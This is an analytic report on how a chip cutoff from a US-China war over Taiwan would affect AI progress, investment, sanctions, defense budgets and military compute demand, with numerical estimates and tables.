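Labs could still look for methods that need less compute. From the same data, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of about twofold to 37-fold. If that rate continued after a cutoff, it would make up for most of the missing chips. After three years, each chip could do about 43 times as much.

Their own equation implies that this pace wouldn't last, because researchers discover methods by running experiments. With E constant in step 2, methods keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery, then with their 0.95 for λ/β, methods would improve about 2.2-fold in the first year on fixed chips and 4.6-fold over three years. If doubling the experiments raised the rate of discovery by only about 40%, the three-year gain would be about eightfold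 with the same λ/β. The less discovery depends on extra experiments, the closer that gain would be to 43-fold.

AI would probably advance faster in the first year of a cutoff than the proportional rule implies. The rule describes the rate at which progress settles after growth in compute slows, and the transition takes months or longer. Labs would also have a backlog of ideas they hadn't had time to test, and they would keep releasing models whose training began before the war. Outsiders might not see the full slowdown until the second year.

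### AI systems as researchers

Everything so far assumes that compute limits research and that the supply of researchers doesn't. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without more chips. If that can happen, their forecast holds only until it begins.

An extension sketched in the same paper adds research labor to the model. The experiments term becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is research labor and α is its weight, assumed to be about 0.67. If labor grows about 1.6 times a year, as OpenAI's staff has, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

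That version also allows a rough test of whether a singularity could happen with a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems do the research, each doubling in the efficiency of the methods lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who find further improvements. Progress speeds up on its own only if α × λ/β is greater than 1. With the estimated values, it is 0.67 × 0.95, or about 0.64, so progress would continue but keep slowing. To keep the pace from falling, each doubling in efficiency would have to roughly triple research labor, which could happen if the AI researchers also became better at the work. However, the values were estimated for OpenAI's human staff and may not apply to machines.

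Evidence from 2026 shows AI systems taking over much of the engineering in AI development but less of the judgment. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. That measures usage and is weak evidence of how much the tools help. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, but its own models did the rating. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just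 hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Tests by outsiders have had less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers written for a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Two case studies and one organization's tasks are a small sample, and models improve quickly enough that a test from July may already be out of date.

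If a war began in 2027, AI agents would probably help most by getting more out of each experiment. They could write code faster, catch bugs before a run wastes a week of compute, and test ideas at small scale first. They would be less help in deciding which experiments to run, the most important decision when chips are scarce.

The agents also need chips. While new hardware keeps arriving, a lab can give its researchers more agents without cutting its experiments, but on a fixed stock of chips any increase in agents takes compute from those experiments. If agents used 1% of a lab's compute on the day of the cutoff and their use kept doubling every month, they would need all of it within seven months, so the lab would soon have to choose between running more agents and running the experiments those agents proposed.

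## Sanctions, market shocks and private AI investment

AI labs can use the chips already in data centers only while someone pays for them. OpenAI and Anthropic have counted on investors to cover the part of their chip rental bills that customer revenue doesn't. A war over Taiwan would frighten those investors within hours, long before the last accelerators reached a data center.

### Where the money comes from

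Most private AI investment comes from the profits of a few very large companies. Google and Meta earn theirs mainly from advertising, and Microsoft and Amazon from software, shopping and cloud computing. Together they now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and chips, most of the cash their businesses bring in.

Companies building AI data centers have begun to borrow. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged almost as much again for a single site in Louisiana. A month earlier Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI and has far less spare cash than Meta, sold $18 billion of bonds. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave borrow against their chips, which the lender can take if the company stops paying.

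OpenAI and Anthropic also sell shares, mostly in private deals with a few big buyers, some of which are their suppliers. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, put about $30 billion into OpenAI that year and sold all its Nvidia shares to help pay for it. The rest of the labs' money comes from subscribers and companies that pay by use. OpenAI's revenue was running at over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and both labs have grown quickly since.

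Companies would first lose the ability to raise money by selling shares. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran crisis exercises with hedge funds, venture capitalists and banks. Its report *Scared Strait* reports that participants would start selling in the opening hours, even if they thought the crisis would probably pass, because they feared being the last to get out. Investors rushing to sell are unlikely to buy stakes in startups. Even a smaller shock can nearly close the market for new shares. Companies going public in the United States raised about $142 billion in 2021 but under $8 billion in 2022, mainly because interest rates rose.

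Borrowing would stop next, but not for every company. In March 2020, even strong companies struggled to sell bonds for a couple of weeks. They then borrowed record amounts after the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate debt. Microsoft and Google could probably borrow again within weeks of a war starting, but Oracle and CoreWeave might not be able to.

The big companies' own cash and the labs' sales would hold up longest. Google's revenue grew by about 9% in 2009, during the worst recession since the 1930s. A war would be harder on Google than that recession was, because many advertisers would have no phones, laptops or cars to sell.

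### How large a shock

The size of the shock depends partly on how much of the danger investors have already allowed for. CSIS's participants thought investors had allowed for some of it. But the Straits Times column on the chip chokehold reports that in spring 2026 bettors on Polymarket put a 20% chance on an invasion by the end of 2027, a risk it calls "certainly not priced into the US stock market". Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026) cites models from BCA Research, an investment research firm, in which a full war cuts the S&P 500 index of large American companies by 40% and a blockade by 10%.

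The best-known estimates of the wider cost measure different things. Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (December 2022) added up the business that a blockade would put at risk: $1.6 trillion in sales by companies that need Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of other trade with Taiwan, and $270 billion of trade with China that banks would stop financing. The total counts sales at risk, so it is not an estimate of lost GDP.

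The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned a study the same year. Jacobs reports that it forecast an 11% fall in American output if Taiwan's chips stopped coming. The study is confidential, so outsiders can't check the method behind that figure, and the association was lobbying for chip subsidies at the time.

Bloomberg Economics published the most complete estimates of the cost of a war over Taiwan in January 2024 (reprinted in The Day as *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*) and February 2026 (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2026). On its website, Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace gives a lower figure for a blockade.

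| Estimate | Scenario | World GDP, first year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | – | −11% | – |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | Blockade | −5% | −3.3% | −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | −10.2% | −6.7% | −16.7% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | −5.3% | −3.2% | −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War | −9.6% | −6.6% | −11% |
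| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | −2.8% | – | −7% |

Bloomberg's economists work through three kinds of damage:

1. They estimate how many chips would go missing, and assume that factories making phones, cars and machinery cut output by the same proportion. In the 2026 war scenario, advanced electronics production outside China falls by 75%.
2. They cut trade between the United States and China to zero, put 50% tariffs between China and America's allies, and close or slow ports across East Asia. Where an industry suffers from both missing chips and lost trade, they count only the larger loss.
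3. They add a financial shock, in the form of a jump in the VIX, an index of how violently traders expect American share prices to move. The jump is about as large as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The estimate of China's economic loss in a war fell by a third between the two editions, mostly because the later one assumes Beijing would stop exporting China's own older chips and keep them for Chinese factories. By the newer estimate, a war would therefore hurt the American economy a little over half as much as the Chinese one, up from two-fifths in the earlier edition.

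For AI the third step is the weakest. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not interrupt the supply of AI chips, and American shares were higher a month later. The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* splits Bloomberg's figure for South Korea into 15.5 percentage points from chips, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance. If the split for the United States is at all similar, the estimate includes very little of the effect of a 40% fall in share prices.

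None of these estimates is known to include lost AI investment. Rhodium Group published its note two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when there was little AI investment to lose. Bloomberg Economics acknowledged the omission in 2026 and said that a market crash and an investment slump could come on top of its 6.6% estimate.

A rough calculation suggests that an American loss of 8% or 9% of GDP is more realistic than Bloomberg's estimate of 6.6%. Suppose AI construction runs at 2% of American GDP and half of that is spent on imported equipment. Stopping it would directly reduce output by about 1%. American households also own around $50 trillion of shares, so a 40% fall in share prices would cost them $20 trillion. If they cut their spending by three cents for every dollar lost, a common rule of thumb, that would take off another $600 billion, or 2% of GDP. Bloomberg's estimate already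 includes a small part of these losses, so adding the full 3% to it would count some of them twice.

### Sanctions and seizures

According to *On Day One* (Bromley and Freymann, 2024), Washington's first economic step would probably be tighter export controls on chips and other critical goods. Chinese AI labs are used to export controls, but financial sanctions would be new. *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis* (Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, 2023) is the main attempt to measure them.

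At the mild end, the G7 countries could block a small Chinese bank that finances the military. The United States did this to the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 for serving Iranian banks, but Kunlun kept operating because it could still deal with other Chinese banks. At the severe end, the G7 could block China's central bank and its four largest commercial banks. That would freeze most of China's $3.3 trillion in reserves and about $586 billion that the four banks hold abroad, and Chinese banks would probably default on $126 billion they owe to G7 banks.

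That report's main estimate is that at least $3 trillion of trade and investment would be at risk. The researchers couldn't observe what share of China's foreign business passes through the four banks, so they assumed it matched those banks' share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. Like Rhodium's $2 trillion, the figure measures interrupted business, much of which would move to other banks in time. China would also keep earning dollars from its trade surplus, and a weaker currency would make its exports cheaper. The researchers doubt that such sanctions would bring much long-term strategic benefit.

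China's strongest means of retaliation are trade and the foreign-owned factories on its territory. In a follow-up report, *Retaliation and Resilience*, Wright, Kratz and colleagues (2024) estimate that a severe confrontation would put $460 billion of G7 companies' direct investment at immediate risk, along with $358 billion of exports to China. The G7 also depends on China for $477 billion of goods. Wright and colleagues don't expect Beijing to answer every sanction in kind, since nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on buyers in the G7. They think it would more likely target goods whose loss would hurt other countries most, such as rare earths and drug ingredients, and try to split Europe from the United States. In *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency*, Shatz, Hafner and colleagues (2025) also conclude that sanctions need allies' support to work well and are unlikely to deter China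 on their own.

Sanctions and asset seizures would have very little direct effect on frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China and have no factories there to lose. The labs' backers are more exposed. Tesla builds about half its cars in Shanghai, and Elon Musk's Tesla shares are a large part of the fortune behind xAI. Chinese labs have even less exposure because they raise most of their money at home, but an asset freeze would prevent them from paying for things abroad, including smuggled chips and rented foreign data centers.

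### Nvidia and OpenAI in the first months

If the war began in January 2027 and nothing left Taiwan, Nvidia's shares would fall much further than the market. They lost about two-thirds of their value between November 2021 and October 2022, even though every factory that made its chips was working. But Nvidia has little debt, so a low share price wouldn't bankrupt it. Its immediate problem would be deciding who gets the accelerators already outside Taiwan, unless the US government decided for it. It would also have to argue with TSMC and the memory makers over who pays for goods stuck in Taiwan or ordered for a packaging line that had stopped.

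On the middle estimate of surviving supply, the industry would deliver 22% of a normal year's accelerators in the first twelve months. Nvidia's accelerator revenue would fall by 78% at unchanged prices, but by only about a third if buyers paid three times as much. Apple would do worse, since Bloomberg's analysts think it could lose over 90% of its iPhone sales and few customers would accept a similar price increase.

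Nvidia would also lose its reason to finance its customers. Its investments in AI labs make sense while it wants them to buy more chips than they can afford, but it wouldn't need to fund buyers if it could sell every chip it had at almost any price.

A market shock would affect OpenAI immediately. Investors often pay in installments, with conditions, and they would check whether those conditions let them withhold later payments. SoftBank would be in a particularly bad position because its wealth is mostly in technology shares, its lenders would want more collateral, and Bloomberg expects a war to shrink Japan's economy by 14.7%.

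Yet OpenAI's need for money would shrink too, because much of it was for computers that would no longer arrive. Suppose a lab earns $60 billion a year and spends $90 billion: $60 billion on renting chips that are already running, $20 billion on new data centers due that year, and $10 billion on staff and everything else. Investors have to provide the remaining $30 billion. If the chips for the new data centers don't arrive, the lab doesn't have to pay for them, and its costs fall to $70 billion. If customers also cut their spending by a tenth, the lab earns $54 billion, leaving a gap of $16 billion. It could close that gap by raising prices 30%, provided it lost no more business. That is plausible, since chip rental prices rose by about that much in 2026 while supply was still growing.

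When a lab's chip rental contract ran out, the cloud company could charge far more for the same chips or keep them for its own models. The length of a lab's contracts might therefore matter more in the first year of a war than its share price.

The worst losses would fall on companies that had borrowed to build data centers and had no chips to put in them, because they would owe interest without collecting rent. Lenders whose loans are secured on working chips would be much safer than in peacetime, since few better chips would arrive to reduce the value of their collateral. If an owner of working chips went bankrupt, the creditors would have good reason to keep the chips running, because an accelerator that costs tens of thousands of dollars uses only about $700 of electricity a year at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

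The loss of money and the loss of chips shouldn't simply be added together, because they would constrain labs at different times. In the first year of a war, labs couldn't buy new accelerators even if investors gave them the money. By the third year, factories outside Taiwan would be making accelerators in volume, and someone would have to pay for both the chips and the factories.

### Russia's AI industry after 2022

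Russia is the obvious example of a country with a substantial AI industry that lost its foreign money and suppliers because of a war. In June 2022 its main search company, Yandex, published YaLM, a language model with 100 billion parameters, one of the largest then available to download. Yandex had trained it on 800 Nvidia chips in 65 days.

Investors reacted before governments did. Russian shares had already dropped nearly 30% from their peak by the day of the invasion of Ukraine, Rhodium Group notes, and they lost about another third that day. Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex, though no government had put sanctions on the company itself. The suspension gave Yandex's bondholders the right to demand $1.25 billion back, more than the company could pay. Yandex bargained with them and survived, but in 2024 its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to local buyers for about $5 billion. The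 whole group had been worth around $30 billion in late 2021.

More than $200 billion of private money left Russia in 2022. About 100,000 computing specialists, a tenth of the total, also left, according to the country's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev. Nvidia stopped selling there. The same seven Russian machines were on the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in November 2021 and in mid-2024, but the best of them had fallen from 19th place to around 40th. Owners don't have to submit their machines, so Russia may have built others in secret.

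Russian companies kept making models. Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber both launched chatbots in 2023, but in 2025 Yandex built one of its strongest models by starting from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex's Dutch parent, renamed Nebius, kept the foreign data centers and over a thousand staff, many of them engineers who had left Russia. Within months of leaving the Russian business, it could buy chips and raise money again, and in December 2024 it raised $700 million from investors that included Nvidia.

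Russian labs would probably have fallen behind even without the war, though they would have kept more of their engineers and had better chips. Russia was a minor player before the war, and the huge spending on AI elsewhere began only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

China's economy is about ten times the size of Russia's, and it has $3.3 trillion in reserves, compared with the roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank assets that the G7 froze. Its banks borrow mostly from Chinese savers, and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent can fund AI research from their own profits. The government could stop engineers from leaving, which Russia mostly didn't do. China does have much more to lose than Russia from a break with foreign companies, which have $3.6 trillion invested there, according to Domino Theory's *Taiwan Invasion Would Bring Severe Economic Pain for China*. But that money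 is mainly in factories and shops, and losing it would harm Chinese employment more than Chinese AI.

The speed of foreign investors' exit from Russia is the part of that episode most likely to recur in a US–China war. Foreign investors would sell Chinese shares without waiting for government orders. This would hurt labs such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

### AI as a war industry

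Some of the money that leaves Asia would go to the United States. People who expect a war to speed up AI can argue, with some evidence, that investors would see AI as the arms industry of the next war. Wood Mackenzie's *Global economic outlook Q3 2026* (2026) lists the AI investment boom among the reasons the world economy held up through the war with Iran, and the reinsurer Swiss Re forecast that the boom would offset that war's damage to growth. Shares in the German arms maker Rheinmetall rose more than fifteenfold in about three years after Russia invaded Ukraine.

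The Iran war shows that investors will keep funding AI during a war that doesn't interrupt the supply of chips, but not what they would do if that supply were cut off. The German arms maker Rheinmetall is a more interesting comparison, because it used the money it received to raise its output from about 70,000 artillery shells a year to several hundred thousand. An AI lab cut off from new chips couldn't turn money into more output.

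As a rough calculation of the effect on a lab's value, suppose investors expect it to make its big profits in six years and want a return of 12% a year for waiting. On the middle estimate, a three-year cutoff delays AI by 26 months, which alone cuts the present value of those profits by 22%. If the war also makes investors nervous enough to want 16%, the total cut is 41%, about the same as BCA Research's figure for the whole market. To offset that, they would have to expect wartime demand to make the eventual profits 70% larger. Some might, especially if the armed forces were signing contracts, but most would be making that bet during a crash, while their other investments were losing money.

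Investors would more likely put their money into whatever was scarce. Companies that already own chips, such as Google and Meta, would look more valuable compared with labs that rent them. So would Intel, Samsung and anyone who could package accelerators outside Taiwan. Investment in these manufacturers could speed up AI development by bringing new factories into use sooner. But a factory takes many years to pay for itself, and if the war ended and Taiwan's fabs reopened, the new factory's owners would be competing with TSMC again. Private investors would want a guarantee against that, which only a government could give.

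## Wartime defense budgets compared with private AI spending

A wartime government could match private AI spending, but only if defense spending rose at least to its Vietnam War share of the economy. It could do much more with less money by lending and offering guarantees. Analysts expect four American companies to invest about $1.04 trillion in 2027, and a Senate committee wants to give the whole Defense Department $1.07 trillion that year.

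### What the companies spend

In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned at least $640 billion of capital spending for the year. Their plans totaled $720–745 billion by July (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*) and $720–740 billion in October. Some of that has little to do with AI. For example, Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and much of the rest to things like warehouses.

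Forecasts for 2027 cover different groups of companies. The $1.04 trillion figure is an analyst consensus collected by the investment bank Jefferies and reported in 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports the forecast from the rating agency Moody's, Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* reports the one from the bank UBS, and 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026) reports TrendForce's.

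| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' consensus | The four companies | – | $1.04 trillion |
| Moody's | The four, Oracle and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| UBS | All AI capital spending | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce | The four, Oracle and four Chinese companies | Over $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

Some of the growth comes only from higher prices. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, mainly because servers cost more, parts are scarce and some suppliers want payment in advance. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

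The companies pay for most of this spending themselves. Moody's calculates that the six companies in its analysis had $644 billion of cash left after dividends in the year to June 2026, so they need perhaps $160 billion from lenders and shareholders to cover the year's spending. If a war frightened those investors away but left advertising and cloud profits intact, the government would only have to fill that gap. The gap will probably be wider in 2027, and a deep recession would widen it further.

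### The American defense budget

President Trump asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026. That is 44% more than the year before, according to the *Overview* (2026) from the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Annual spending bills would provide $1.1 trillion of this. The other $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate majority pass a budget law without the other party's votes.

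The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts research, development and testing at $343.7 billion, or 24% of the request. Most of that pays for developing and testing weapons. The request labels $58.5 billion as AI and command systems:

- $46 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", meaning government-owned AI infrastructure, spread over several years
- $6.8 billion to build AI into military equipment and office work
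- $2.3 billion for two battlefield command systems
- $2.2 billion for research on new AI techniques

Another $54 billion is for drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems. Together, AI, command systems and autonomy make up just under 8% of the request. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so the $46 billion for AI infrastructure equals about 20 days of their spending.

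Congress has not passed a full-year defense budget. In July the House voted 216 to 212 for a $1.15 trillion defense authorization bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. An authorization bill sets policy and spending limits but doesn't supply money. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a spending bill with $203 billion for research and $285.6 billion for weapons purchases. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is running on a stopgap that keeps funding at about last year's levels and expires on December 11.

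The AI infrastructure money is the least certain part. The Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion from the reconciliation request into its own bill, but $40.6 billion of that goes to new munitions contracts. The remaining $28 billion or so can't cover the $46 billion requested for AI. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so from January Republicans can't pass a reconciliation law on their own. A war would change how Congress votes, but the Pentagon would enter it without the AI infrastructure it had asked for.

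### What earlier wars would cost today

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that the committee's bill equals 3.22% of GDP, which implies an economy of about $33.3 trillion. The table applies peak defense shares from earlier periods, rounded from the federal budget's historical tables, to an economy of that size. Those shares also include some defense spending outside the Pentagon, such as nuclear weapons programs, so the comparison is a little uneven.

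| Period | Share of GDP | In today's economy |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, 1944–45 | about 37% | $12.3 trillion |
| Korean War, 1953 | about 14% | $4.7 trillion |
| Vietnam War, 1968 | about 9% | $3.0 trillion |
| Reagan's military buildup, 1986 | about 6% | $2.0 trillion |
| Trump's request for 2027 | 4.4% | $1.45 trillion |
| Senate committee's bill for 2027 | 3.2% | $1.07 trillion |

Share of GDP measures how much of the economy Americans were willing to give to a war. The committee describes its bill as the largest annual defense appropriation in American history, but that comparison adjusts only for inflation. Share of GDP is more useful for a comparison with private investment because the economy has also grown enormously since 1945. The four companies' 2026 plans come to more than 2% of GDP, well over twice the peak of the Apollo program. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP was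 about one-ninetieth of the wartime defense budget.

### Three wartime budgets

The table shows how much of the defense budget would have to go to AI to match the four companies' spending if a war raised the budget to 5%, 10% or 20% of GDP. It assumes the companies spend $730 billion in 2026 and the consensus forecast of $1.04 trillion in 2027. The last column shows what AI would get if it kept the 4% share that AI and command systems have in the current budget request.

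| Defense budget | Total | To match 2026 | To match 2027 | AI money at today's 4% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of GDP | $1.67 trillion | 44% | 62% | $67 billion |
| 10% of GDP | $3.33 trillion | 22% | 31% | $134 billion |
| 20% of GDP | $6.66 trillion | 11% | 16% | $269 billion |

If AI kept its current share of the defense budget, even a budget of 20% of GDP would provide about a quarter of what the companies expect to spend on AI in 2027. To provide more, the government would have to treat AI as one of the main purposes of the war.

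The 5% budget would leave very little for AI, because the fighting would use up most of the roughly $590 billion it adds to the Senate committee's bill. That bill has $202.9 billion for pay and benefits, $47.2 billion for additional munitions and $42 billion for ships, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The Pentagon's request has $131 billion for core operations, training and maintenance. If pay rose by half as reservists were called up, munitions spending quadrupled, and spending on ships and on operations and repairs doubled, the increases would take about $420 billion. If none of the remaining $180 billion or so went to replacing lost aircraft, it would equal about a sixth of the companies' 2027 spending.

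Those increases are guesses, but the munitions figure is probably not too high. The committee complained that American operations in 2026 had exposed the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks", and that was after a war with Iran, a much weaker opponent than China.

Defense spending at 10% of GDP would exceed the committee's bill by about $2.3 trillion. Doubling pay, tripling operations and repairs, quadrupling shipbuilding, raising munitions spending tenfold and tripling the $102 billion that the request gives to aircraft would use about $1.2 trillion of that. The remaining $1 trillion or so could match the companies' AI spending, but only if the government spent nearly all of it on AI, with nothing extra for satellites, missile defense or aid to allies. Members of Congress from shipbuilding states would probably object.

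A defense budget of 20% of GDP could fund both the war and AI development. The government could quadruple current Pentagon spending and still have more than $2 trillion left. But no country reaches 20% unless the war is going badly or spreading, and by then workers and materials would be scarce. In the Second World War, private investment fell from roughly 15% of American GDP in 1941 to about 3% in 1943, partly because the government stopped factories from making cars and other civilian goods. Because the government would be competing with AI companies for the same electricians and copper, much of its AI spending would replace theirs rather than add to it.

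All three budgets would also be smaller if the war shrank the economy. An 8% fall in GDP would cut a defense budget of 10% of GDP by about $270 billion, twice what AI would get from that budget at its current share of defense spending.

### From a vote to a delivery

Congress approved $40 billion in emergency funding three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it has been much slower to fund the war with Iran, which it never declared. That war began in February 2026, and the administration requested $67 billion for it. The request was still stalled in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

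After Congress approves defense money, officials have to write requirements, choose suppliers and obligate the money by signing contracts. Then the suppliers have to build what they sold. The tax and spending law of July 2025 gave the Pentagon roughly $150 billion through reconciliation. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had obligated only half of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee had a reason to stress the delay, because it wants defense money to go through its own annual bills. Deliveries would lag further behind, so a limited war could end before much of the money voted for it had bought anything.

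The government could buy AI chips faster than a destroyer because it could order existing products, but there would be few to order if supply were cut off. Google says about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. If the same share held for all four companies, about $680 billion of their expected 2027 spending would go to equipment. The middle estimate is that 13–17% of a normal year's supply would survive the loss of Taiwan, worth about $100 billion at prewar prices.

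The government wouldn't need to match private spending in the first year, because the $134 billion from the 10% budget would be enough, at the old prices, to buy every accelerator the companies could have bought. If it spent $300 billion, the price would triple, and the extra $200 billion would go to whoever owned the chips.

### Loans, guarantees and permits

The best argument for state funding is that a government can prompt private investment without replacing it. For example, a government could take on the risk that Taiwan's fabs reopen and undercut new ones elsewhere.

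The government could use a purchase guarantee to protect fab owners against falling prices. Suppose it guarantees prices for ten years for a hypothetical fab that sells $8 billion of wafers a year. If Taiwan's fabs come back after three years and prices fall by a quarter, the government pays the owners $2 billion a year for seven years, or $14 billion in all. If Taiwan's fabs never reopen, it pays nothing. In 2020 the American government ordered Covid vaccines before trials had shown that they worked, and companies built production lines during the trials.

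Loans also let the government finance more than it budgets, because Congress has to set aside only the losses it expects. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital can already lend up to $200 billion under the 2025 law, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $20 billion to cover expected losses on that lending. At that ratio, the $67 billion that AI would get from the smallest wartime budget could support $670 billion of loans, nearly as much as the four companies' 2026 spending. Expected losses would almost certainly be higher in a war. If they were 30 cents on the dollar, $67 billion would support only about $220 billion of loans, and a loan for a data center with no chips to put in it might lose more than that.

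The same document includes a $23.6 billion request for purchases under the Defense Production Act, under which the president can put government orders ahead of a company's other work and pay companies to expand. The listed uses include microelectronics, of which advanced packaging is a part, as well as missiles, castings and batteries. Since packaging would be the main bottleneck after a cutoff, a few billion dollars spent on it in 2027 might do more for AI than a hundred billion spent in the first year of a war. But this money also depends on reconciliation.

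Supporters of a crash program could cite American synthetic rubber production in the Second World War. Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia in 1942 cut the United States off from about nine-tenths of its natural rubber. The government paid for dozens of synthetic rubber plants and had private companies run them. American output rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. Like chips today, rubber was an essential product that came almost entirely from Asia, and public money replaced the lost supply in about three years.

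Rubber was much easier, though, because chemists already knew how to make it and American farms and oil refineries supplied the raw materials. A new fab would depend on imported machines and materials and on scarce engineers. The rubber program is evidence that a government can finance and organize a new industry in wartime, but only weak evidence that a new chip industry could be making accelerators in three years.

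Emergency powers could also speed up construction. Moody's warns that a grid connection for a data center in northern Virginia can take years. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that Congress still hadn't finished its work on permitting reform in December 2026. A wartime president might not wait for Congress. Under the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can already order power plants to keep running in an emergency, and in 2025 he used that power to stop a Michigan coal plant from closing. But that power doesn't supply new gas turbines or large transformers, which buyers already wait years for.

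Electricity would probably constrain AI less in a war than it does now. On the middle estimate, accelerator production would still be at half its earlier level in the third year of a cutoff, so the country's data center power needs would grow more slowly than in peacetime. Faster permits would help fabs and packaging plants most, but only if officials granted them in the first months, since a fab takes years to build even without delays.

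## Military claims on computing power and engineers

In a war, the American government could give military orders priority over the labs' own work on chips already in data centers. Running AI models for the armed forces would probably take only a few percent of the computing power that labs use for research. Losing engineers to military projects could slow the labs' research more.

### What the armed forces would use

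| Use | What AI does | Model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Translates intercepted messages, searches reports, spots vehicles in satellite pictures | Small models for pictures, a large language model for text |
| Targeting support | Combines sightings and suggests targets | Mostly small models, with a large one to summarize |
| Cyber defense | Finds and repairs software flaws, detects intruders | Frontier models |
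| Logistics | Plans fuel, spare parts and transport | Ordinary planning software, with a language model for paperwork |
| Drones | Recognizes targets and steers when the enemy jams the radio link | Small models that run on the drone |

Among military uses, only cyber defense clearly needs the best model available. A defender has to find a flaw before the attacker does, so a model a year behind the enemy's could be nearly useless. A logistics model that plans fuel deliveries well doesn't get worse when the enemy buys a newer one. The armed forces could do much of their text work with open-weight models on their own machines, without help from an AI lab.

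Drones can't rely on a model in a distant data center, because jamming would cut the connection. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also argued that frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The law firm Jones Walker treats this as an engineering judgment. Amodei made this argument while refusing to let the military use his company's model for such weapons, but nobody has publicly shown that he is wrong.

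### What running the models would take

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about three-quarters of a word. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its servers generated about 1,850 tokens a second on each of their chips, which are similar to the H100. The estimate below uses 500 tokens a second, because frontier models may be larger and military servers would be less busy at some hours. At that rate, one H100-equivalent produces about 43 million tokens a day.

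The five biggest American labs used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If their compute grows as fast as the industry's, they will have about 15 million at the end of 2026. If they all divide it as OpenAI did in 2025, half will go to research. The Department of War has nearly three million military and civilian staff.

| Case | Daily users | Tokens per user per day | H100-equivalents needed | Share of research compute |
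|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1 million | 20,000 | 460 | Under 0.01% |
| Agents for a third of the staff | 1 million | 10 million | 230,000 | 3% |
| Agents for everyone, all day | 3 million | 30 million | 2.1 million | 27% |

If all of this came out of research compute, it would set the labs back by about 12 days of peacetime compute growth in the middle case and about four months in the heaviest. Agents that work without a human user would add to the total. A million cyber defense agents, each generating 50 tokens a second around the clock, would need another 100,000 H100-equivalents. The user numbers are guesses, and the token numbers could be ten times too high or too low.

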